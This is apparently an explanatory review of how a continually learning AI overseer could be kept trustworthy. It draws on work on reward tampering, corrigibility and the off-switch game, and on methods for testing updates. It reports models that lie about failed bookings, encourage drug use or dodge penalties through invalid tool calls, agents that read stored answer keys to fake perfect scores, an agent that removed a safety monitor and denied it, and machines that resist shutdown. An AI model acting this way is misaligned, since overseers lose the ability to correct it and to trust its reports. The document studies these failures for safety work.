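| Reward under whatever settings apply at the time | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both | It gains by tampering |
| Reward under its present settings, allowing for how new settings would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks | It resists correction |
| Reward under its present settings, ignoring how new settings would change its later actions | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds | It cannot prepare for corrections it expects |
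| The reward the user intends, with feedback as evidence about it | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds | It may dismiss valid corrections if its designer misjudged how feedback relates to what users want |
| The reward it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds | It may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under that policy |

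The last two designs are meant to make learning uninfluenceable, but they don't rule out every bad way of learning. An agent that wants better evidence about the user's intentions might interrogate the user aggressively. Both designs can also require a lot of computation.

Everitt and colleagues suggest other designs for systems that might feed false information to their reward function. One bases the reward on everything the system has done and observed, so that the function can detect when the system has strayed from an acceptable course. In its purest form this is impractical, because a developer who could specify the right course in such detail could program it directly. Another design bases the reward on the system's beliefs. If an AI reviewer believes that an action deleted somebody's files, keeping the deletion out of the log does not increase its reward. This works only if the reward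 function can interpret those beliefs accurately.

All of these results depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. Most of the designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people or systems can see the reward function, an agent might gain by changing it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The paper is also purely theoretical and leaves open how to specify a good reward, so an overseer that never tampers with the complaints it receives will still learn the wrong lesson if those complaints are biased.

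### What models have learned from user feedback

These theories describe agents that plan ahead, but a model can learn to influence its feedback without planning. Training only has to sample varied behaviour and reinforce whatever earns good ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small safety-trained model, on conversations that these users had rated very high or very low.

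In one setting, the model had to book tickets, but its booking tool returned an error. The simulated users could not see the error and gave poor ratings when the model mentioned it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft in users who wanted approval for these acts.

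Such users need not be common. When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. An average conversation would therefore have looked normal, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem with a second model, GPT-4o mini, which was in effect an AI overseer. It read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings and led it to steer more users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful encouragement, though it sometimes improved the model's test scores.

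These results are less certain because other language models played the users, and some of their reactions were unrealistic. Work with real people has since found milder versions of the problem. As Meta's chatbot learned to earn hearts, its tone became more cheerful. Han and colleagues also found that when hearts were weighted too heavily, it ended replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often use a heart to close a conversation. This is reward hacking, and it resembles what the customer service agent did when it learned from its stored ratings to give refunds.

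Cursor's Composer, which was trained on live user responses, is a more recent example. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that users kept 2.28% more of the code edits from the model trained this way, and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, than with the existing version. But the model also learned two ways to avoid bad scores.

The first involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, so the failure never counted against it. This comes close to tampering, because the model's behaviour determined which of its failures were used in training. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

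Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Asking is often right, so this habit was harder to recognise as a fault. If it had continued, the model would have edited code far less often. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

An overseer could learn the same habit if it lost points for wrong verdicts but not for cases it referred to a person. Suppose the imaginary reviewer referred half of the 200 harmful actions it reviewed to users. If the users did as well as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, they would catch about 14 of the 100 and approve the other 86. None of those 86 would count as the reviewer's mistakes, so it would seem to have become more accurate and more cautious.

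Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when a model fails to do what they need. Each attempt then works like a bug report. This is plausible for a coding assistant, whose users want working code and can usually tell when they don't have it. It is much less reassuring for an overseer, because if it learns to approve more harmful actions, its users' work goes more smoothly until the damage appears.

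### When the overseen agent influences the signal

An agent may be able to influence the overseer's learning even if the overseer can't. The definitions of riggable and uninfluenceable learning cover only the learner's own choices. Suppose the coding agent, not the overseer, decides which team settles a dispute about the standard. An agent that gains from approval will choose the product team, and the probability that the overseer adopts the lenient standard will rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

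An agent can also affect what people see before they give feedback. In the booking experiment, users gave good ratings to false reports because they could not see the failed bookings. An overseer that learned from the same ratings would have learned to approve those reports. If a coding agent describes a deletion as routine cleanup, the user may not make the complaint that would have corrected the agent's reviewer.

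Wahi saw agents corrupt their own test results more directly. They found stored answer keys in their working environment and scored 100%, although their real ability was about 68%. A developer who used those results to correct an overseer would have marked its objections as mistakes and taught it to approve bad work.

None of these experiments tested whether an agent can mislead an overseer that keeps learning, so nobody knows how often it would happen. Developers can check corrections before an overseer learns from them, but harmful training data can pass a safety screen, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026).

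## Is an overseer that accepts correction safer than one that does not?

Because bad corrections can get past screening, people sometimes need to undo what an overseer has learned or switch the overseer off. An overseer that lets them do this is generally safer than one that resists, if the people in charge have reasonable judgement. But an overseer could become more accurate and less willing to accept correction at the same time. In the best-known mathematical model of the problem, learning removes the machine's reason to accept correction.

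### Learning is not the same as accepting correction

A frozen overseer doesn't learn between releases, but people can still overrule it, replace it or turn it off. Another overseer could learn quickly but resist correction, for example by restoring its own memory after an administrator deletes an entry.

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee who ignores criticism and is crafty enough to block every attempt to fire them. An employer can tolerate a stubborn employee as long as the employer can still fire them.

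Soares and colleagues set out an influential list of requirements in 2015. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they wanted an agent to tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, to avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, and to tend to repair broken safety measures.

An overseer that accepts correction gives people a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on its judgement being good. The first version of any advanced system will probably contain errors, and developers can limit the damage from the ones they find if the system lets them correct it. But they can't assume that it will. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation, because it would then do worse at that goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee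 once it has been switched off.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) looks for conditions under which a machine would do better by leaving its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait, which gives a person the chance to switch it off first. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

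Suppose the imaginary reviewer of coding agents plans to start allowing a type of database command that it used to block. The change is worth +10 to the company if these commands are safe and −20 if they aren't. The reviewer puts the probability that they are safe at *p* = 0.6. A person who looks at the plan makes the wrong decision 15% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. The expected values are:

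- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching off: 0
- deferring to the person: 0.6 × 0.85 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.15 × 20 = 3.9

The reviewer does best by deferring, because the person will stop most bad changes and allow most good ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never makes a mistake, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the plan is good or bad. A shutdown by such a person, unlike one caused by lightning, shows that the plan was bad, so a robot whose goal is what is best for the person loses nothing by allowing it.

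The result is weaker when people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Adults can be inattentive too, and the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the person checking the reviewer's plan missed bad changes as often, deferring would be worth about −0.9 even if they never stopped a good change, and the reviewer would do better to switch itself off.

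### What happens after the machine has learned

Now suppose the reviewer studies more cases until it puts the probability that the commands are safe at 0.95. The person hasn't changed.

| Probability that the change is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a person who errs 15% of the time | Defer to a person who never errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 7.925 | 9.5 |

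The reviewer stops deferring because it now expects a better result from acting at once than from deferring to a person who sometimes errs. At 95% confidence that a change is good, it expects the person to block a good change more often than they catch a bad one, and often enough to outweigh the greater harm from a bad change. The switch happens at about 92%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The incentive to defer, which is the value of deferring minus the value of the best alternative, is

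Δ = *σ*² *E*[π′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth *U*, and π′(*U*) is how steeply that probability rises with *U*. *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot learns, *σ*² shrinks and so does the benefit of deferring, but the loss from being wrongly overruled remains as long as the person makes mistakes.

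If the reviewer's 95% is accurate, the company gains only 0.575 per change by letting it act alone. But if the reviewer learned from bad data and the true probability is still 60%, acting alone is worth −2 instead of the 3.9 from deferring, a loss of 5.9. Deferring is therefore still the better choice if there is more than about a 9% chance that the learning went wrong in this way.

### Fully updated deference

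In the basic game, the robot can learn about the person's preferences only by waiting to see whether the person switches it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The reviewer could have a reason to do the same. If it could find out for certain whether the commands were safe and then act only if they were, its expected payoff would be 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 3.9 from deferring.

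This is close to an objection called the problem of fully updated deference, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, raised against the research agenda of Russell's group at Berkeley. It holds that a machine's uncertainty gives it a reason to defer to people only until it has learned what it can from them. If it is pursuing the wrong goal by then, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to let people stop it.

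Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is meant to optimise human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI has a reason to study people because it is unsure which colour they prefer, but nothing it learns about colours will make it reconsider the paperclips. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* adds that even a permanently misaligned agent would try to learn what people value, because the knowledge is useful. An overseer's growing understanding of its users is therefore poor evidence that it will do what they want.

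Russell and his colleagues offer a partial reply in the original paper. A machine that knew exactly what people wanted would do it, so people would not need to switch it off for having the wrong goal. The switch would still be useful if people knew something about the world that the machine didn't. For example, an AI reviewer might know that a company wants to keep its customer data but not that a particular database holds the only copy.

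In 2017, Milli and colleagues proved that if a machine has correct beliefs about people's preferences, departing from their orders when it expects to do better works at least as well, on average, as always obeying them. On this view, a machine that stops deferring when it knows better is working as intended. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this behaviour is desirable or a flaw. The answer depends on whether the machine's beliefs are correct, and people most need an off switch when those beliefs are wrong.

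### A machine that is wrong about what people want

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI supported, examined what happens when the machine's beliefs are wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, the machine tries to maximise a person's reward, but only the person knows exactly what that reward is. Carey added a programming error to the machine's formula for the reward.

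In the main example, the machine chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is either 0 or 1. The risky plan is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The person knows *θ*, while the machine initially treats both values as equally likely. But in 10% of cases, the machine's formula has a plus sign instead of the minus, so it calculates that the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky plan whatever the person advises. The machine is rightly uncertain about *θ* but treats the formula as certain, so learning the true value of *θ* doesn't help.

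The faulty formula and *θ* = 1 occur together in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9, so people can expect a net loss however well they instruct the machine. An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the faulty machine calculates that carrying on is better.

Carey then tried several remedies:

- **Forcing the machine to obey the switch.** The person can order the safe plan and then a shutdown. A working machine earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the machine can find a way to avoid the switch altogether, the faulty version takes it and the expected loss returns.
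- **Rewarding the machine for shutting down.** With a large enough reward, even a working machine shuts down, and people get nothing from it.
- **Making the machine indifferent.** It receives as much for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on. In one version, this worked when avoiding the switch cost the machine a little, but failed when avoiding it brought a tiny benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

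A machine can also pass a test of how well it predicts people's choices and still have such a fault. Milli and colleagues proposed that a machine follow orders for a while, and act on its own only if it could predict those orders accurately. Carey imagines a machine whose software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. Because it can't tell the two actions apart, it predicts the person's choices perfectly, but it performs the bad action every time it acts alone. If the good action is shutting down, the machine will never obey an order to shut down. A reviewer that didn't distinguish between deleting temporary files and deleting backups could pass a similar test.

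Carey's example shows that a reviewer's uncertainty protects people only against the mistakes it covers. A designer could program the reviewer to allow a 9% chance that its learning went wrong, but the software that handles that 9% might itself be faulty. Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module that developers can check thoroughly and that still works when the rest of the system contains large errors. The system should also have no incentive to remove the module. The example uses invented numbers and a deliberately severe error, so it can't show how often real systems would fail in the same way.

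### Later formal work

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. It calls the original paper's bell curve and model of human error typically unrealistic.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL-type agent will shut down appropriately if it can work out the hidden quantity it is uncertain about, controls whether it shuts down, and knows everything the person has observed, and if the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. An agent might also behave well without meeting these conditions. But users of an AI reviewer will sometimes object to correct decisions, and they often know things about their own projects that the reviewer can't see. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the case of the only copy of a database, where the switch is especially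 useful.

Theorists also disagree about whether an agent should be allowed to cause its own shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants agents that neither prevent nor cause the pressing of their shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the ban on causing it, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down. This seems right for overseers, since users would want a reviewer that detects that its memory is corrupt to ask for a shutdown.

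### What developers ask of their models

Overseers built on language models don't normally calculate expected values as the robot in the game does, so these results can't be used to predict when one would start to resist. Developers mostly try to train models directly to accept correction, and some publish the principles they are aiming for.

OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the principles for its models, on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI wants models to use good judgement "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares the update in detail with the August version. The August version already barred models from making it a goal to avoid shutdown. The new one has a separate principle on oversight that no user or developer can override. GPT must cooperate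 when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and must not hide relevant information or evade monitoring. It can object through legitimate channels.

Under the same principle, GPT must treat its own judgement as fallible even when it is confident, which is the biggest difference between OpenAI's approach and the off-switch game. A reviewer that followed the principle would still accept a person's veto at 95%, although its own calculation favoured acting alone. OpenAI also says benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one it wants models to pursue autonomously, whereas the robot in the game defers only because it is trying to do what is best for the person.

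*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes guidance that GPT should help users reflect, but should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This comes close to addressing fully updated deference, because under it even a model that predicts its users well should leave the decision to them.

Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The code bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company intends the code to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. The code is therefore evidence of Microsoft's plans, not of how its current models behave.

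Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Rule-following is easier to verify than good character, because testers can check whether a model obeyed a particular order to stop. But good character might carry over better to situations the rules don't cover.

Published principles are weak evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. A week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

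### Accuracy and acceptance need separate evidence

An overseer's record of accepting corrections may be a poor guide to what it will do later. In the example, the reviewer defers at every level of confidence between about 26% and 92%. Somebody who watched it learn over that range would see it improve steadily and accept every veto until it stopped deferring. Real overseers may not change so abruptly, but the customer service agent that suddenly began granting refunds also had a good record beforehand.

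Accuracy tests on held-out cases can show that an overseer now misses 10% of harmful actions instead of 20%, but not whether it would let an administrator delete a rule that it rates highly. To find that out, testers have to correct the overseer when it is confident, including when it is right. If it accepts a mistaken correction, it will then make an avoidable mistake, so a test that counts only correct verdicts could penalise it for behaving as its developer intended.

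It also matters whose corrections the overseer accepts. A reviewer that obeyed the coding agent it was checking would be useless. A reviewer that could choose who corrects it might accept every correction while sending its disputes to the most lenient team. The Model Spec's principle covers people with the authority to correct the model. A test of whether an overseer accepts correction should also include orders from people and agents who lack that authority, which the overseer should refuse.

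## How can a learning overseer earn trust?

A learning overseer can earn trust if its developer tests every update before it takes effect and can undo it afterwards. These checks take time, so most overseers should probably learn in approved batches instead of continuously. Even good checks can't find harms that nobody recognises, and an update that makes an overseer more accurate can still mislead the people who use it.

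### Frozen, batched or continuous learning

The developer of the imaginary reviewer could freeze it until the next release, update it in batches after someone approves the changes, or let it learn from each correction immediately.

| | Frozen until the next release | Updated in approved batches | Updated continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of error | It repeats them until the release | It repeats them until the next batch | It can stop within minutes, if someone reports them |
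| Drift | Its own rules stay put, but the agents it checks may change | Tests can catch drift at each batch, if they cover the right cases | Drift can build up between tests |
| Corrupted feedback | Has no effect before the release | People can remove it before it has any effect | Takes effect before anyone checks it |
| Better choice when | Harms change slowly, or nobody can test updates well | New harms appear every few weeks and mistakes are costly | Harms change within hours and mistakes are easy to see and undo |

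By a rough calculation, updating the reviewer in weekly batches provides most of the benefit of continuous learning. Suppose agents start using a new kind of harmful command ten times a week, and the reviewer misses it every time until an update teaches it otherwise. If releases come every 13 weeks, the command will on average first appear halfway between two releases, so the reviewer will miss it about 65 times. With weekly batches and a day of testing, it will miss about six. With continuous learning, it might miss only one or two. This holds only if somebody reports the first miss. Otherwise, the reviewer will go on missing the command under all three arrangements.

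Weekly batches are realistic, since Sangfor needed less than a day to update its guard. Testing also takes far more computation than learning. In one round that Wahi measured, AI models used about 15,000 tokens (short chunks of text) to diagnose the failures, write a change and grade it, while testing the change on 100 cases used about 45 million. A developer who wanted an overseer to learn from each correction would have to run a test every time or skip most of the tests.

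Freezing suits a judge that compares this month's agents with last month's, because it has to apply the same standard to both. Freezing is also safer for a developer with poor methods for updating. Judges updated with the simpler methods that Xu and colleagues tried caught fewer critical cases than a frozen judge did. Continuous learning can also work, as it did when Choi and colleagues let a guard learn from live requests after it had judged them.

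A developer could also combine batches with a limited form of continuous learning. The reviewer could start blocking a newly reported kind of command at once, but the block would expire unless someone approved it in the next batch. The reviewer could never become more lenient without approval, because a mistaken permission could lead to the loss of a database, while a mistaken block would cause a few days of false alarms.

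### Verifying the error

Before an overseer learns from a correction, someone with nothing to gain from the answer should check that the correction is right. This rules out the user whose work the overseer blocked and the agent that proposed the action.

Another AI system can help, but its verdict is not enough when the stakes are high. Wahi describes a contract clause with an illegal 36-month term and a stray semicolon. An AI system correctly flagged the term, but an AI judge failed it for not flagging the semicolon. Another judge gave 4 out of 5 to software that contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge had noticed the error handling and praised it as defensive.

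The developer has to examine a random sample of approvals to find the misses that nobody complains about. The imaginary reviewer's 9,800 approvals include 40 harmful actions, so people would have to check about 245 approvals to find one.

### Fixed checks ahead of the judge

Once the developer has a verified correction, a person or program has to turn it into a change. In Wahi's design, one AI model diagnoses the failures, another drafts a change to the system's instructions, and a third, the Teacher, grades the draft. A separate coordinator runs the tests and applies the change.

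Before the Teacher sees a draft, ordinary software checks it. The software rejects drafts that contain too many edits or examples, that tell the system to read files or run commands, or that would break the format of its output. The Teacher can't overrule these rejections. If *M* is 1 when a draft passes the fixed checks and *T* is 1 when the Teacher approves it, the coordinator applies the draft only if

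*M* = 1 and *T* = 1.

It then tests the changed system and keeps the change only if

*R*(new) ≥ *R*(old),

where *R* is the share of training cases that the system passes.

The fixed checks come first because persuasive text can sway a judge but can't change a count of edits. Wahi had also found that rewriting an AI judge's instructions did little to improve it. Over four rounds of stricter definitions and extra rules, the judge's exact agreement with reference scores for 54 collections of code never rose above the original 46.3%. It reached 51.9% when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score rather than after.

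The design's record is encouraging but thin. Over about 50 rounds of changes, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals:

- Six were changes that the Teacher had approved and that then made results worse. One cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.
- Three were drafts that told the system to read files or run commands.
- Two were drafts with too many examples. The drafting model's own instructions allowed three examples and the software allowed one, so these look like false alarms.
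- One was the empty scoring rubric, although Wahi says elsewhere that an early prototype adopted that rubric and a person caught it.
- One was a perfect score on a test that should have been impossible to pass.

Testing the changed system therefore stopped more bad changes than the fixed checks did. The Teacher's six mistaken approvals also show why a developer shouldn't rely on an AI model's opinion of an update. The Teacher reads the text of a change, which doesn't reveal how the system will behave.

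### Held-out cases

A developer who tests an overseer on the cases it learned from will overestimate its accuracy. When Wahi tuned a judge on 15 collections of code, the judge matched the reference scores on 80% of those 15 but on only 51.9% of all 54 collections.

Wahi's later design splits the cases once, at the start, and hides one part from every model that helps to write changes. The coordinator extracts only the overall pass rate from the hidden cases, so nobody can tailor a change to a particular failure among them. In the largest set, one round of changes raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi treats this as good evidence that the improvement was general. But the gain on the hidden cases amounts to only two more passes, and repeating a test without any changes could move the result by one case.

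How many cases would be enough? Suppose an update lowers the imaginary reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 15%. The developer tests the old version on one set of harmful actions and the new version on another. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, each set needs about

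*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases. This gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 harmful actions for each version. Anthropic had 52 real ones when it measured auto mode. On 52 cases, the old version would miss about ten and the new one about eight, a difference that luck could easily produce or hide.

Measuring false alarms takes even more cases because they are rare. To tell a 0.4% rate from a 0.6% rate, the developer would need about 19,500 harmless actions for each version, though these are easy to collect.

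Held-out cases also become less reliable with repeated use. A useless update has about a 2.5% chance of passing a test like this as an improvement. If a developer tries 50 useless updates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 72%. An overseer that updated every five hours, as often as Cursor's Composer sometimes does, would make 50 updates in less than 11 days. The developer therefore needs a steady supply of new cases and should keep some for a final test before a major release.

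The held-out cases also need correct answers. In one of Wahi's experiments, an AI judge compared a system's explanations with reference explanations and gave too much weight to certain keywords. The model that rewrote the system's instructions began stuffing explanations with those keywords, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system had not become better at finding defects. Held-out cases would not have exposed this if the same judge had graded them.

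### Old successes and the old version

An overseer's average accuracy can improve even if it makes new mistakes, so the developer should also check the cases that the old version got right. The simplest way is to run both versions on the same actions. The developer uses only the old version's verdicts until the comparison is finished, so a bad update can't do harm during the test.

Suppose the two versions of the reviewer judge the same 200 harmful actions, with these results.

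| | New version catches it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version catches it | 156 | 4 |
| Old version misses it | 14 | 26 |

The update fixes 14 misses and adds four, so misses fall from 40 to 30. The developer can look at the four new misses before deciding whether to adopt it. If all four are deletions of backups, the update may not be worth having.

Testing both versions on the same actions also requires far fewer of them, because both versions face equally hard cases. With these rates of disagreement (7% of harmful actions newly caught and 2% newly missed), the developer needs about 7.84 × (0.09 − 0.0025) ÷ 0.0025, or 275 harmful actions, instead of 900 for each version.

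In live use, nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful, but people can examine the ones on which the versions disagree. This takes far less work than examining every action, though it will not reveal the 26 harmful actions that both versions approve.

### Planted cases

A developer can also mix known harmful actions into the reviewer's ordinary work, set up so that they do no damage if the reviewer approves them. This measures the miss rate in use and is especially good at detecting a sudden collapse. Suppose the developer plants 20 cases a week and investigates whenever the reviewer misses eight or more. If the true miss rate is still 20%, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 3% of weeks. If the rate has jumped to 60%, the developer will notice within the week about 98% of the time. Small changes would take much longer to detect, because they could require 900 cases,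 which would take 45 weeks to plant.

Like any test, this only works if the reviewer can't recognise it, so the developer should replace the planted cases often.

Wahi recommends planting another kind of case, one that no honest system can pass. The idea came by accident from a contract-checking test that treated an ordinary full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a serious violation. The systems that had found stored answer keys passed this test too when they scored 100%, which showed that they were cheating. The systems got perfect scores on six sets of tests in all, but scored between 35.3% and 88.9% without access to the answers.

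An impossible case takes almost no effort to write, and it can expose ways of cheating that the developer never thought of. But a system that cheated selectively could fail it on purpose, though Wahi has not seen this happen.

### Keeping records and a way back

The developer should record each correction, who verified it, what it changed and how the overseer scored before and after. If the overseer starts approving a harmful command in June, the developer may then be able to trace the error to a correction made in May. In Wahi's design, everything the system has learned is kept in two documents that people can read: the current instructions and a scorecard of every round. The models that propose changes start afresh each round, so they can't build up notes that nobody checks.

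The developer also needs a way to restore an earlier version of the overseer, and the overseer must not control that process. If a bad update was live for a week, restoring the old version keeps the update from causing more mistakes, but somebody still has to recheck that week's approvals. This is another reason to record which version made each decision.

### When a better overseer helps its users less

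Even an update that passes all these tests can make things worse for the overseer's users. They may have learned where it tends to fail, and the update can make that knowledge outdated.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed this with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also ignore Marvin and get the right answer another way, which earned nothing. To make money, they had to learn when Marvin was wrong. It might, for example, be wrong only on blue squares.

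Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, it now made mistakes on only part of the old group, such as small blue squares, and those players did better than before. For others, it made mistakes on objects it used to get right, so they had to learn its weaknesses again and did worse than if Marvin had never improved.

The game's payments made such disruption costly. A player who always knew when Marvin was wrong would earn 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting one wrong answer would erase that gain. The result therefore applies best where a mistake does much more harm than a success does good, which is true of most overseers.

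Suppose the engineers who use the imaginary reviewer know that it is bad at spotting leaked passwords. They check its approvals of commands that send data outside the company, and they catch 80% of the leaks it misses. The update makes the reviewer better at spotting leaked passwords but worse at spotting harmful deletions.

| | Missed leaks | Other misses | Leaks that engineers catch | Harms that get through |
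|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 30 | 10 | 24 | 16 |
| After the update | 5 | 25 | 4 | 26 |

The reviewer's own misses fall from 40 to 30, but the harms that get through rise from 16 to 26 because the engineers are still checking for leaks.

Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the comparison of the two reviewers above, it is 156 out of 160, or 97.5%. Ordinary retraining can produce a much lower score. When the researchers trained simple models to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000, the second model was clearly better overall, but its compatibility score was only 40%. Developers can raise the score by adding an extra training penalty for mistakes on cases the old version got right. In these experiments, a moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly,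 but achieving a very high score could reduce it a lot.

### Telling people about updates

People can't adjust to an update they don't notice. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people to identify faces in old photographs with a search tool that switched at random between a 2017 face recognition model and a much better one from 2021. The old model returned 378 possible matches on average, and the new one returned 20. Even so, participants could tell whether the model had changed since their last search only 48.9% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They reported a change 57% of the time when there was one and 62% of the time when there wasn't. Each search usually involved a new photograph, which made comparison harder, but users of an overseer rarely see the same case twice either.

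Simply announcing an update creates a different problem, because it can raise trust without a matching gain in accuracy. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, had 300 people judge an AI's labels for shapes or animals, half of them unfamiliar. The AI was right 80% of the time, then 20%, then 80% again. Before it recovered, some participants read that its model had been updated, while others read an apology, a promise to improve, a denial or nothing. The AI was equally accurate for everyone, yet those who read about an update ended up trusting it more than they had at the start, and significantly more than those who read the promise.

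In this experiment, the AI did improve after the announcement. But participants could check only the familiar items, and they used the AI's success on those to decide whether to trust it on the rest. If an overseer made fewer of the errors its users can see but more of the others, an announcement could raise their trust when it should fall.

Showing people the effect of an update can help them judge it, but the choice of example matters a great deal. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied 280 people who corrected a character that collected coloured balls and avoided lava in a simple computer game. After each round of corrections, the software proposed a new strategy for the character. Some participants watched the old and new strategies on the board they had just corrected, and others watched them on a board where the two strategies' scores differed most.

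When the new strategy was worse overall, people who saw it on the board they had corrected made the right choice only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw it on the board with the biggest difference. The researchers had warned everyone that updates could make the character worse. Yet people who saw the corrected board rated their demonstration higher for showing how their feedback had changed the character.

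A user who corrects the imaginary reviewer and sees it block the same command the next day is in much the same position as the people who saw the corrected board. Showing the user the decisions that changed most, including the ones that got worse, would be more useful. This is harder than in a game, where Solomon and colleagues could use a scoring rule to determine which strategy was better. Without one, a developer would have to use cases with verified answers, such as the four harmful actions that only the old reviewer caught.

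### How the law treats systems that keep learning

Regulators have dealt with a similar problem in medicine, where a device's software may change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their first application. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Some changes still require a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

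The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that, as guidance, it does not create legally enforceable duties.

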